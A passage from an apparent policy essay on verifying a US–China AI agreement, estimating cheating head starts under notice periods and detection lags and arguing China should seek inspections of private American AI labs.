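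Suppose a partner can't tell whether China resembles the past leaver or the past cheat in the invented example, and gives the two equal weight. With twelve months' notice and an 18-month detection lag, China's expected head start is 1.08 months a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.92. In the third row of the table, where verification deters most cheating, the estimate is about 0.23, with a range of only 0.18 to 0.27. Good verification is therefore especially useful with a partner whose record is thin, because misjudging that partner then does much less harm.

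Beijing has more evidence about the United States. The American record suggests that an open exit is more likely than a hidden breach, especially under Trump, so China has good reason to ask for long notice and strict exit terms. It should also seek inspections. A secret American missile programme was difficult because Congress had to fund it, but private companies build most American AI and could do forbidden research without a public vote in Congress.
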